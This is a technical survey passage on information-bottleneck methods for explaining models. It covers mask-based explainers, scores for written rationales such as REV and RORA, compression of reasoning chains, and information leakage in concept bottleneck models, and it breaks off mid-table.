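Paranjape and colleagues point out that a mask can be independent of the text while the visible words are not. Their example is a mask that always shows everything. The same is true of a mask that always shows the first five words of a review. A reader may learn a lot about the review from those words, but learns nothing from the mask alone because the mask is the same for every review.

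The earlier two-bit review, with adjective A and time of posting B, shows how this affects VIBI's bound. Each mask below is the same for every review.

| What the mask shows | Information in the mask, I(X;M) | Complexity, I(X;T) | VIBI's bound on complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The bound in the last column is I(X;T) ≤ I(X;M) + H(X), which Bang and colleagues derive in the supplement. T is computed from the input X and the mask M, so it cannot carry more information about X than the two of them together. Together they carry H(X), because they include X itself. The derivation splits H(X) into I(X;M) + H(X|M) and then replaces H(X|M) with H(X), which is at least as large. The bound is therefore never below H(X), which is already the most information any explanation can carry about X, so it cannot show how compressed T is.

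Training can ignore H(X) because it is constant, but the remaining penalty limits only the information in the mask. The results for different values of β are consistent with this. When β is above 1, the true bottleneck objective is highest for an empty explanation, but VIBI with five words had nearly the same hard-mask fidelity at β = 0.001 (65.7%) and β = 100 (65.4%). In practice, the limit on the explanation is k, which the user fixes in advance.

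The penalty on the mask does have one use: it discourages the explainer from encoding the model's output in its choice of words. Suppose an explainer shows the first word of a review when the model's output is positive and the second word when it is negative. The approximator can learn this code and predict the output perfectly, even if the words are "the" and "film", so a high fidelity score does not rule out such a code. If the two outputs are equally common, the mask carries 1 bit, so a penalty on I(X;M) increases the explainer's loss for using the code.

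Paranjape and colleagues also penalise only the mask, but their derivation includes the content of the selected sentences, which they estimate as π times the entropy of the text. They can leave this term out when π is fixed, because it is then constant. They also tested letting the network set π itself. Without the content term, the network kept 96% to 98% of the sentences. With the term, using a tuned constant in place of the unknown entropy, it kept 45% on film reviews and 14% on fact checking, fairly close to the targets of 40% and 20%. The sparse prior therefore controls length because a person has set π.

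A fixed prior also penalizes constant masks too heavily. With π at 0.2, always showing the first two of ten sentences gets the same penalty as choosing the best two for each text, even though the constant mask doesn't depend on the text.

### A separate channel for each feature

A selection treats each feature as either present or absent. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, instead let a model use part of a feature, such as whether it is day or night without the exact hour. Their method, the distributed information bottleneck, encodes each feature Xᵢ separately as a noisy signal Tᵢ, and a network then predicts Y from all the signals together:

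maximise I(T₁,…,Tₙ;Y) − β Σ I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ)

The penalty is on the content of each feature, so the objection to penalising masks does not apply. The features must be encoded separately but can interact in any way afterwards. Training starts with β near zero and gradually raises it, so a single run gives a series of models, from one that uses all the information to one that uses none. Murphy and Bassett measure the information in each channel with the usual upper bound and a standard Gaussian reference.

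One dataset records bicycle rentals, with 12 features that describe the date, time and weather. As the total budget grew, the model made finer distinctions within each feature.

| Total bits | Hour | Apparent temperature | Working day | Season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Commuting times, the middle of the night, and the rest | Roughly hot or cold | Not used | Not used |
| 4 | Morning and evening commutes now separate | Roughly hot or cold | Used | Not used |
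| 8 to 16 | Nearly everything | Finer differences | Used | Winter separate from the warmer seasons |

With four bits, the distributed model predicted rentals about as well as a neural additive model, which lets each feature have any effect but can only add the effects together. The additive model's typical error was 100 bicycles. With a nearly unlimited budget, the distributed model's error fell to 38, close to the 36 of the best unrestricted model in the comparison. The gain over the additive model comes from interactions between features, such as a morning rush that happens only on working days. The distributed model was the best of six models on two of four other datasets and ranked in the lower half on the other two.

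Murphy and Bassett trained this model on squared error, so β is no longer measured in bits of relevance. One bit need not correspond to a yes-or-no question, because a channel can use it to make many values partly distinguishable. For the days of the week, the channel set weekends apart from weekdays and separated other pairs of days to varying degrees. Murphy and Bassett show how distinguishable the values are by computing how much the noisy signals for each pair overlap. They warn that the results are easy to over-interpret. The method shows which distinctions the model can use, but not whether a higher temperature raises or lowers the prediction.

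In an earlier paper, *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems* (2022), Murphy and Bassett tested the method on a circuit of logic gates with ten binary inputs and one output. Because the output is a function of the inputs, the ordinary bottleneck has no useful intermediate solutions. Separate channels avoid this problem because they restrict the information before the inputs interact. As β rose, the model dropped inputs in several steps, and the last one left was the input with the fewest gates between it and the output. They then calculated the exact mutual information between the output and every subset of inputs, and found that each set the model had kept was the most informative of its size. This is strong evidence for the method, though only on a small problem without noise.

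### Realistic inputs and counterfactuals for time series

Feeding only the selected words or features back into the original model gives it an input unlike its training data, as an image with holes would, so the output may reveal little about the selection. VIBI avoids this by training a separate approximator, but the fidelity score then depends partly on how good the approximator is.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, make the masked input realistic again before passing it to the classifier. Their method, TimeX++, gives each point in a series a probability of selection and samples a mask from these probabilities. It fills the hidden points with background noise drawn from the data, and a generator network then produces a smooth, complete series close to this filled-in version. Training penalizes differences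 between the classifier's outputs for the new and original series, and a further penalty keeps the new series similar in distribution to real data.

The generator receives the whole original series along with the mask, so information from the hidden points can get into the new series. Only the penalty for departing from the filled-in version discourages this. The compactness term has the same weakness as VIBI's because it compares only the mask with a fixed prior. The default prior for these explanations is 0.5, so the compactness penalty is 1 bit for any point whose status is certain, whether visible or hidden, and it does not favour short selections.

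The method finds the right points more often than competing methods. Zheng and colleagues tested it on four artificial datasets, in which they knew which points determined the class, and on a set of heartbeat recordings. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the points.

| Dataset | TimeX++ | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.891 | 0.832 |
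| SeqComb-UV | 0.847 | 0.712 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.759 | 0.688 |
| LowVar | 0.947 | 0.869 |
| Heartbeats | 0.660 | 0.472 |

These results are for a transformer classifier. With a convolutional network on FreqShapes, the older method Integrated Gradients did better, at 0.991 compared with 0.913. The generated series were mostly closer to the real data than series with zeros or averages in the hidden parts. Removing the penalty on the distribution lowered the score from 0.891 to 0.830 on FreqShapes but only from 0.759 to 0.748 on SeqComb-MV.

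For real datasets without known answers, Zheng and colleagues replaced the top 10% of points with zeros or averages and measured how much worse the classifier performed. TimeX++ had the best average rank. However, this test gives the classifier the kind of unrealistic input that TimeX++ was designed to avoid.

TimeX++ can also produce counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that change the classifier's prediction. For a heartbeat classified as abnormal, a counterfactual would show what change would make the classifier label it normal. TimeX++ changes the input only where its mask allows, and uses a prior of 0.1 to keep the mask small. An unrestricted search tends to find tiny changes across the whole series that change the prediction but mean nothing to a doctor.

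On Epilepsy, a dataset of brain recordings, 94.6% of TimeX++'s counterfactuals produced the intended class, with a mask covering 14% of the points. CoMTE, which copies segments from another recording, always succeeded but replaced nearly the whole series. On heartbeat data, TimeX++ succeeded 84.8% of the time with a mask covering 8% of the points. A small mask does not guarantee a small change. On three of the six datasets, including heartbeats, TimeX++'s altered series were further from the originals in squared distance than CoMTE's. Once trained, TimeX++ was more than 100 times faster than the other counterfactual methods because it does not search anew for each input.

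Zheng and colleagues argue that counterfactuals verify the selections, since changing the selected points changes the output. The check is a good idea, but the two kinds of explanation use different priors and training targets, so a counterfactual may change points that the other explanation did not select.

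## Scoring explanations written in words

A written explanation can include facts that the input does not contain and state them in any form. Asked how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, a language model might answer "bark" and add that a bark is the sharp cry of a dog. Here X is the question, Y is the answer and T is the added sentence. Mutual information is the same for a clear sentence and an encrypted copy of it, so researchers who score text choose a fixed reader, usually a language model, and measure how much information that reader gets from the explanation.

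### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined usable information, or V-information, for a chosen family V of predictors. V might be every classifier that training could produce from a particular network. Each predictor turns an explanation into a probability for each possible answer, and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right one. H_V(Y|T) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V achieves with the explanation, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any achieves without it. Usable information is the difference:

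I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. The variational lower bound on relevance has nearly the same formula, but a weak decoder makes that estimate too low. The definition of usable information includes the reader's limits, so a text that the reader cannot follow has little usable information.

In the two-bit film review, only the adjective A predicts the recommendation. Suppose an explanation states whether A equals B, the time of posting, and then gives B. Together the two statements reveal A, so the relevance is 0.531 bits. Let V be the predictors that weigh each statement separately and add up the evidence, as logistic regression does. Neither statement predicts the recommendation on its own, so the information usable by V is zero. If someone works out A from the two statements and writes it down, the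 usable information rises to 0.531 bits.

Usable information violates the data processing inequality, under which processing T cannot add information about Y. Xu and colleagues count that as an advantage. Their example is intercepted messages in code, which become useful only after someone decrypts them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that usable information also depends on direction, because predicting Y from T can be easier than predicting T from Y.

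Often the reader already has something, such as the question. Hewitt and colleagues proposed a conditional form in 2021 that counts only what the explanation adds to it. If R is what the reader already has,

I_V(T→Y|R) = H_V(Y|R) − H_V(Y|R,T)

V must include predictors that ignore the explanation, so neither form can be negative on average. A single explanation can still have a negative score. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets this to mean that the model would predict better without the input.

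Xu and colleagues also proved that an estimate from samples approaches the true value as the sample grows, if V is not too flexible and its probabilities are never extreme. However, the value is meaningful only relative to V.

### REV and the restated answer

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, used the conditional form to score written explanations. They wanted to give no credit to explanations that merely repeat the question and answer, which language models often produce. The method works as follows:

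1. Combine the question and answer into a statement that adds nothing. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh, the statement is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. Chen and colleagues call this a vacuous rationale.
2. Train one language model to produce the answer from this restatement alone, and a second to produce it from the restatement and an explanation. Both start from T5 Large, and the training data contain correct answers and human-written explanations.
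3. For a new explanation, take the log probability that the second model gives to the answer and subtract the log probability that the first model gives to it.
4. Average the scores over the test set.

A positive score means the explanation adds information in favour of the answer. A score of zero means it adds nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means it supports a different answer. The examples below come from ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five possible answers each. In each pair, the first explanation was written by a person, and the second is a database sentence that happens to contain the answer.

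| Question | Answer | Explanation | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| How is a dog likely to communicate with another dog? | bark | A bark is the sharp cry of a dog, fox or seal, and dogs use it to communicate | 2.11 |
| | | Bark is covering | −4.37 |
| Where would you put a car near your house? | driveway | A driveway is a place near the house where a car can go | 0.48 |
| | | Driveways are located in cars | 0.43 |

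If the logarithms are natural, a score of 2.11 means the explanation made "bark" about eight times as probable. "Bark is covering", which is about trees, made "bark" about 80 times less probable. But the method gave almost the same score to a sensible remark about driveways and an absurd one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV does not check whether an explanation is true.

Since no probability exceeds 1, the 2.11 also implies that the first model gave "bark" a probability of at most 12%, even though the word was in the restatement. That model received neither the question nor the list of options, so it had to predict which word in the restatement was the answer. REV therefore partly measures how much the explanation helps with that prediction.

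Chen and colleagues compared REV with two older scores, RQ and LAS. RQ measures how much more often a model predicts the correct answer when it has the explanation. LAS measures the same thing for the answer the explaining model gave, and averages separately over explanations that reveal the answer and those that do not. Bare restatements get high scores on both RQ and LAS.

Crowdworkers judged explanations from four sources for 230 ECQA questions. They preferred human-written explanations, followed by those from a model given the correct answer, a model that answered before explaining, and a model that explained before answering. REV ranked the sources in the same order, while LAS and RQ reversed the last two. This is modest evidence because it concerns the order of only four averages. For 250 explanations by GPT-3, REV matched people's judgments 80% of the time on whether an explanation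 supported its answer. But these explanations were high-quality, so a score that rated every explanation as supporting its answer might also have matched people's judgments often.

REV measures how well an explanation supports an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Chen and colleagues applied it to the reasoning that the language models GPT-3 and LaMDA wrote before answering common-sense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but the average REV score was 0.92 for GPT-3's reasoning and 0.99 for LaMDA's. Within each model, reasoning for right and wrong answers had similar scores.

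### RORA and explanations that give the answer away

An explanation that ends with "so the answer is true" helps a reader predict the answer without giving any reason for it. This is called answer leakage, and REV's restatement does not always correct for it. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA* that if the restatement itself reveals the answer, as easily happens with yes-or-no questions, H_V(Y|R) is close to zero and a good explanation has almost nothing left to add.

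RORA tries to make the reader ignore the words that leak the answer:

1. Train a small, simple classifier to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on most across the dataset. A model this simple can pick up shortcuts but probably can't follow an argument.
2. Have a language model rewrite those words as if the answer were "true", and again as if it were "false". Each version keeps the original question and the correct answer.
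3. Train the reader on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on patterns that predict the answer in one version but not in another. The rewritten words no longer go with the correct answer, so the reader learns to disregard them.
4. Subtract the log probability that a model gives to the answer from the question alone from the log probability that the trained reader gives to it from the question and the explanation.

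Simply deleting the suspicious words would not work well, because the gaps themselves can be informative.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written explanation is that Norris is a person, that horses are bigger than people, and that people can ride horses. They also scored three alternatives: the same facts with the answer added, a restatement of the question and answer, and the answer alone.

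| Explanation | RORA with T5 | RORA with DeBERTa | Same score without leak handling | REV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | 0.381 | 0.121 | −0.038 |
| Facts and the answer | 0.119 | 0.348 | 0.673 | 0.145 |
| Restatement | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.505 | −0.005 |
| Answer alone | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.673 | 0.147 |

If leaks are not handled, the answer alone scores 0.673. If the unit is nats, that is almost all of the 0.693 nats of uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. RORA reduces this score to close to zero and leaves the score of the facts nearly unchanged. REV gives its highest score to the answer alone.

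The two RORA columns also show that the score depends heavily on the reader. The same facts score more than three times as high with DeBERTa, a stronger language model, as with T5. Scores from studies that use different readers are therefore not comparable, even when both use RORA.

Three crowdworkers rated each explanation that four language models wrote for 229 questions. RORA ranked the models in the same order as the crowdworkers did, with GPT-4 first, then GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5. RQ gave the same ranking, so the ranking alone does not show that handling leaks helps. Scores for individual explanations separate the methods better. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. RORA's correlation is still low, as it accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings.

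RORA's scores depend on settings that someone must choose. On StrategyQA, the restatement's score fell to zero only when the threshold for suspicious words was strict, and too large a penalty pushed every score towards zero. RORA's first step looks for words that give the answer away across the whole dataset, so it could miss a leak in unusual wording.

Many recent evaluations use a large language model to judge explanations instead of measuring information in bits. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) uses GPT-4o to list the new information in an explanation, and counts the explanation as informative if the list is not empty. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) uses a large Qwen3 model to rate informativeness from 1 to 5. These ratings are easier to obtain than REV or RORA scores because they need no trained readers, but each comes from a single model and does not measure how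 much an explanation improves a prediction.

### Rewriting explanations with a bottleneck

The bottleneck can also help produce text. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called EIB that improves a draft explanation. A large language model, OPT-13B, writes the draft from a question and its answer. A smaller network then compresses the draft into 12 noisy vectors, which a copy of GPT-2 uses to write a new explanation.

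In bottleneck terms, X is the draft, T is the set of vectors, and Y is the question together with its answer. The complexity term is the usual upper bound with a standard Gaussian reference. The relevance term is usable information, with GPT-2 reconstructing the question and answer from the vectors. β is 0.0001, so the penalty on complexity is small.

Li and colleagues had no pairs of bad and good explanations to train on, so they made some by damaging 6,848 human-written explanations. They repeated phrases, swapped in wrong words or sentences, added or removed negations, shuffled sentences and inserted loosely related material. The network learned to recover the originals from the damaged versions.

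Three people rated explanations from 1 to 3 on a sample of examples. The ECQA results below include a simpler alternative, in which the large model writes eight drafts and a trained filter picks one.

| Explanation | Sufficiency | Conciseness | Average number of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 2.02 | 1.73 | 27.5 |
| Draft rewritten by EIB | 2.17 | 2.59 | 15.5 |
| Best of eight drafts | 2.30 | 1.77 | 27.2 |
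| Best of eight, rewritten by EIB | 2.35 | 2.56 | 16.6 |
| Human-written | 2.83 | 2.60 | not reported |

EIB made the explanations about as concise as human ones. It improved sufficiency only a little, and less than choosing among eight drafts did. The raters did not agree closely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.37 and 0.67 for these groups of explanations.

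The bits in this method describe the vectors, not the finished text. The copy of GPT-2 that writes the new explanation also receives the draft, the question and the answer, so information can bypass the bottleneck. The bottleneck terms still seem to help in training. Without them, the rewritten explanations averaged 23.2 words instead of 16.6 and were less similar to human-written ones.

### Seven models shorten their own explanations

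Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, tested how short explanations can be before they stop helping. They used the 2,590 four-option school science questions in ARC-Challenge, in English and in a Persian translation.

Seven language models answered each question and explained their answer. Each model then wrote nine shorter versions of its explanation, with word limits 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% below the original length. A program blanked out option letters and exact copies of the options' text in the explanations. A small model with 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen3 1.7B, then received the question, the explanation and the four options, and gave each option a probability. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak define sufficiency as the probability this model gives the correct option.

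The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average probability of the correct option, in per cent, with full explanations.

| Source of the explanation | English accuracy | Persian accuracy | English probability | Persian probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 71.17 | 47.85 | 80.71 | 72.82 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90.74 | 80.24 | 87.32 | 76.60 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 90.00 | 75.04 | 86.18 | 71.63 |
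| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.77 | 82.06 | 85.74 | 78.08 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.76 | 79.62 | 86.76 | 75.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.34 | 82.60 | 86.18 | 79.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.20 | 78.38 | 83.05 | 74.77 |
| Command R | 85.00 | 69.23 | 81.81 | 66.12 |

Accuracy rose by 14 to 20 percentage points in English and by 21 to 35 in Persian. The gains in probability were much smaller. In Persian, explanations from Command R and Mistral Small lowered the probability below the baseline of 72.82%, although they raised accuracy.

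The cause may be an error in the baseline probability. When the scorer picks a wrong option, the correct one can have a probability of at most 50%, because the wrong one has at least as much. With an accuracy of 47.85%, the average probability of the correct option can therefore be at most 73.9%, and the reported figure is just under that. To reach that figure, even a scorer that was completely certain whenever it was right would have needed to give the correct option 48% on average whenever it was wrong. A small model is unlikely to behave like this on translated questions. In every row with an explanation, the average probability is slightly below the accuracy, which is the more usual pattern.

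Shorter explanations helped less. When explanations were cut by 90%, accuracy in English stayed above 84% with those from DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, but fell below 75% with those from Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small. The decline was steeper in Persian. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak also used a language model to measure how close the short versions were in meaning to the full ones. Sometimes the probability of the correct option dropped noticeably even though the similarity was at least 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

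The paper concludes that models can often shorten explanations substantially while preserving sufficiency. However, its results show that sufficiency declines as the length limits tighten, and it does not define how large a drop still counts as preserving sufficiency.

### Whether the study measures a bottleneck

Zahedzadeh and Bahrak present the study as an approximation of the bottleneck objective. They replace I(T;Y) with the probability of the correct option and I(X;T) with length, and both replacements change what the results mean.

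The scorer also receives the question and the options, so its performance does not measure the information in the explanation. In English, its accuracy is already 71% with an empty explanation. If accuracy is still 75% after 90% of the explanation is cut, most of that accuracy comes from the question. The conditional form of usable information would be a better measure, because it counts only what the explanation adds.

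Two sets of explanations can also have the same average probability but different average logarithmic penalties. Suppose one set always leads the scorer to give the correct option a probability of 0.8, while another leads it to give 0.99 four times out of five and 0.04 the fifth time. Both average 0.8, but the average penalty is 0.32 bits for the first set and 0.94 bits for the second. The second set's penalty is higher because the scorer occasionally gives the correct option a very low probability.

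Word count is a valid proxy for an explanation's complexity only if every word carries the same amount of information, but a rare technical term carries more than a stock phrase.

Explanations can also leak the chosen option, because the program removes only letters and exact copies. A paraphrase of the option stays in, and so does a sentence like "Plants take in ___ to make sugar", which a reader can complete from the list of options. The explaining models are mostly far larger than the scorer, so a hint about which option they chose would raise the scorer's accuracy even if the explanation gave no reason. The study has no test that separates the effect of such hints from that of the reasoning, such as giving the scorer only the larger model's answer.

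The results show that text from larger models helps a small model answer science questions, and that some models' text still helps when it is very short. However, they do not give a point on a bottleneck curve.

### Bottlenecks for chains of reasoning

Many language models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers have begun to train these models using the information bottleneck, with the chain of reasoning as T, mainly to make them more accurate or reduce the computation they need.

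Lei, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck*, start from the original objective with a weight of 2 on relevance, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.5 on complexity. They cannot compute either term, so they assume that the overall distribution of reasoning text stays fixed during training, and then replace an entropy term that takes a lot of compute with the advantage. Reinforcement learning already computes the advantage to measure how much better than expected a choice turned out. The resulting rule encourages variety at points in the text where the advantage is positive and discourages it where the advantage is negative.

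With this rule, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on three mathematics competitions rose from 31.5% to 33.7% under one training method and from 40.6% to 42.7% under another. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, and two of the competitions have only 30 problems each. After so many substitutions, the final rule no longer contains an estimate of mutual information, so the gain is weak evidence about the bottleneck itself.

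Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, object that the ordinary bottleneck ignores an important fact: a model can still look at the question when it writes its answer. They therefore reward only what the reasoning adds to the question:

maximise I(T;Y|X) − β I(X;T)

They argue that access to the question breaks the chain Y – X – T, but the chain holds under their definition of Y as the correct answer, because the model writes T without having seen Y. I(T;Y|X) is therefore zero. The chain would break if Y were the model's own answer, which the model bases on T. A mathematics problem already determines its solution, so reasoning cannot add Shannon information about it. Reasoning increases usable information by making the solution easier for a limited model to find.

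In practice, Massoli and colleagues reward a language model for correct answers and penalize it for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its reasoning. The penalty is the token's surprisal, which is −log of the probability that a separate language model gives the token based on the preceding reasoning, without the question. If that separate model gave every token the same probability, the total would be an ordinary penalty on length. With 100,000 possible tokens, the penalty would be 16.6 bits per token. Massoli and colleagues prove this equivalence, which shows that using word count to measure complexity assumes every word is equally probable.

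One of their models, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 44.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, using 6,747 tokens per answer. After training with a mild penalty, it scored 46.3% with 5,101 tokens. When a larger language model was used to calculate the penalties, it scored 44.7% with 3,370 tokens. In a separate comparison at matched lengths, penalizing surprisal gave accuracies 1.6 to 3.9 percentage points higher than penalizing every token equally. This is the best evidence so far that a penalty based on information can work better than one based on length, although many of the gains on individual benchmarks are within the margin of error.

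Other work that doesn't use a bottleneck also finds that reasoning text is redundant. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) uses entropy to decide which steps to skip, and reports 35% to 57% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. In *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), randomly deleting half the tokens in a model's reasoning lowered its score on 500 mathematics problems only from 92.8% to 90.6%. The model still had the question, and reasoning text often states its result more than once, so some copies of the answer probably survived. Half the tokens may therefore be unnecessary for producing the answer, but a person might need many of them to follow the argument.

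### Why a sufficient explanation can be unfaithful

*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) lists 12 qualities of a written explanation. An explanation is plausible if it sounds right, and faithful if it is supported by the model's actual computation or the evidence the model received. REV, RORA and the ARC-Challenge study do not measure faithfulness, because they use only the question, the answer and the explanation's text. Two models that write the same correct derivation for a physics problem get the same score, even if one worked out the answer and the other had memorised it.

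In an experiment in the REV paper, Chen and colleagues added random noise to a model's internal representation of a question about the likely effect of doing housework all day. Without noise, the model answered "get tired", and its explanation scored 1.36. With enough noise, it answered "backache" and explained that a backache is a condition of being tired. That explanation scored 1.29. The noise had caused the change in answer, but the model gave a different reason, and the score hardly changed. The first explanation also did little more than restate the question and answer, so REV should have scored it near zero.

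Using the model's own answer as the target measures fidelity, not faithfulness, because a made-up reason can predict that answer perfectly. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something that might influence the model and check whether the explanation reflects its effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) does this by asking language models to compare two summaries, one from a language model and one from an older system, and explain their choice. Each model sees the summaries with correct source labels, swapped labels, meaningless labels or no labels. If swapping the labels changes the ranking but the written reasons mention only fluency and coverage, those reasons leave out something that influenced the choice.

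## Checking whether a concept layer carries extra information

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings or a hooked beak, and then uses the concept scores to predict a label, such as the bird's species. Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020. In the bird example, X is the photograph, Y is the species and T is the list of concept scores, with one score Tⱼ for each concept. The training data also include the true answer for each concept, written Cⱼ.

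A user can read the scores and correct them, which researchers call an intervention. If the model wrongly reports black wings, the user overwrites that score and the model predicts the species again. The correction only makes sense if the score for black wings describes the wings. Leakage occurs when a score carries information about something other than the concept it is named after. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

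### How a score of 0.83 can reveal the species

Suppose there are four equally common species, and a model gives these scores for "red beak":

| Species | Has a red beak | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.83 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.81 |
| 3 | No | 0.19 |
| 4 | No | 0.17 |

Rounding the scores gives a concept accuracy of 100%, and a user would see no meaningful difference between 0.83 and 0.81. But the part of the network that predicts the species receives the exact scores, which identify the species. The true concept carries 1 bit of information about the species, while the score carries 2 bits.

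Training on the concepts does almost nothing to prevent this. Giving the two red-beaked species different scores raises their average cross-entropy from 0.2863 bits, the value if both scores were 0.82, to only 0.2864 bits, while telling the two species apart reduces the species loss by one bit.

The risk depends on how the model is built. In joint training, both parts of the network learn together, so the loss for the species can add extra information to the scores. In independent training, the two parts learn separately, using the true concepts, and the species predictor never learns to use small differences in the scores. Soft models pass on the exact scores, while hard models round them first, which removes the difference between 0.83 and 0.81.

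### Why the architecture limits no information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the name is misleading because training requires each Tⱼ to be sufficient for its concept but not minimal. A score is a real number, so in the worst case it could encode the whole photograph and still predict its concept perfectly. When the concepts alone do not determine the class, encoding extra information in the scores can lower the class loss.

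They tested this on MPI3D, a set of artificial images whose properties are all known. The task was to predict an object's shape, and the concepts were its colour and size, the background colour and the height of the camera. Two models that pass on only rounded concepts predicted the shape correctly 24% of the time, while an ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 99.9%. The concepts alone are not enough to reach that accuracy, so the ordinary model's concept scores must have carried extra information about the shape.

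### Measures of leakage

The MPI3D comparison is close to the definition in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), where leakage is any accuracy above that of the best predictor given the true concepts. Other measures use bits. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) proposed concepts-task leakage (CTL), which is how much more information a score carries about the target than the true concept does. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) divide this difference by H(Y), which gives (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 for the red-beak score. Parisini and colleagues also measure how much more information two scores carry about each other than the true concepts do.

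CTL can miss a leak when the score predicts its own concept poorly. Suppose the red-beak score depended not on the beak but on a crest that only species 1 and 3 have. It would carry 1 bit about the species, as the true concept does, so CTL would be zero. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses I(T;Y|C), the information the score adds about the class once the concept is known. This measure is 1 bit for both the crest and the original leak.

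A low score can also mean that the prediction depends little on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector and so has more room for other content. An energy-based model scored 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image instead of the concepts. Each figure comes from one training run.

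Researchers can also test for leakage without estimating mutual information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so a model that still predicts the class well must get the information some other way. In these tests, a "label-free" model, whose concepts come from a language model instead of human annotators, leaked strongly. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) cite a similar finding by Yan and colleagues (2023) that replacing concepts with random words can give similar accuracy.

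### Penalising what the concept does not explain

Almudévar and colleagues' remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty on I(Tⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information a score carries about the photograph once the concept is known. T comes from X alone, so

I(Tⱼ;X|Cⱼ) = E log [p(tⱼ|x)/p(tⱼ|cⱼ)]

The distribution p(tⱼ|cⱼ) is unknown. Replacing it with a chosen distribution q(tⱼ|cⱼ) gives an upper bound, for the same reason as with complexity:

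I(Tⱼ;X|Cⱼ) ≤ E D_KL(p(tⱼ|x)‖q(tⱼ|cⱼ))

The only difference is that the reference distribution now depends on the concept.

Almudévar and colleagues use a Gaussian reference centred at 3 when a concept is present and at −3 when it is absent. The encoder adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the reference. If the encoder's mean for a photograph is μ, the divergence is then

D_KL = ½ (μ − 3)² nats

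for a present concept, with −3 in place of 3 for an absent one. Suppose the encoder places one red-beaked species at 2 and the other at 4. The penalty is 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, for each photograph, and the noisy score carries about 0.49 bits about which of the two species it is. Placing both at 3 removes the penalty and the leak, and the score still shows that the beak is red. The noise also hides very small differences, such as the one between 0.83 and 0.81.

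The penalty also gives interventions a clear meaning. In an ordinary soft model, it isn't obvious what number a user should enter for "red beak: yes". Researchers usually use the 95th percentile of the scores before conversion to probabilities for "yes", and the 5th percentile for "no". In the leaky example, this replaces both 0.83 and 0.81 with the same value and erases the difference that distinguished the species, so a correct intervention can make the prediction worse. In a minimal model, the value for "yes" is 3, and ideally the score holds no other information that the user could erase.

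Almudévar and colleagues compared three strengths of the penalty. In the table below, leftover information is the percentage of the uncertainty about held-back properties that the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts reveal. The held-back properties all help determine the class. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, CUB has 200 bird species and AwA2 has 50 animal species.

| Dataset | Leftover, ordinary | Leftover, weak penalty | Leftover, strong penalty | Class accuracy, ordinary | Class accuracy, weak penalty | Class accuracy, strong penalty |
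|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
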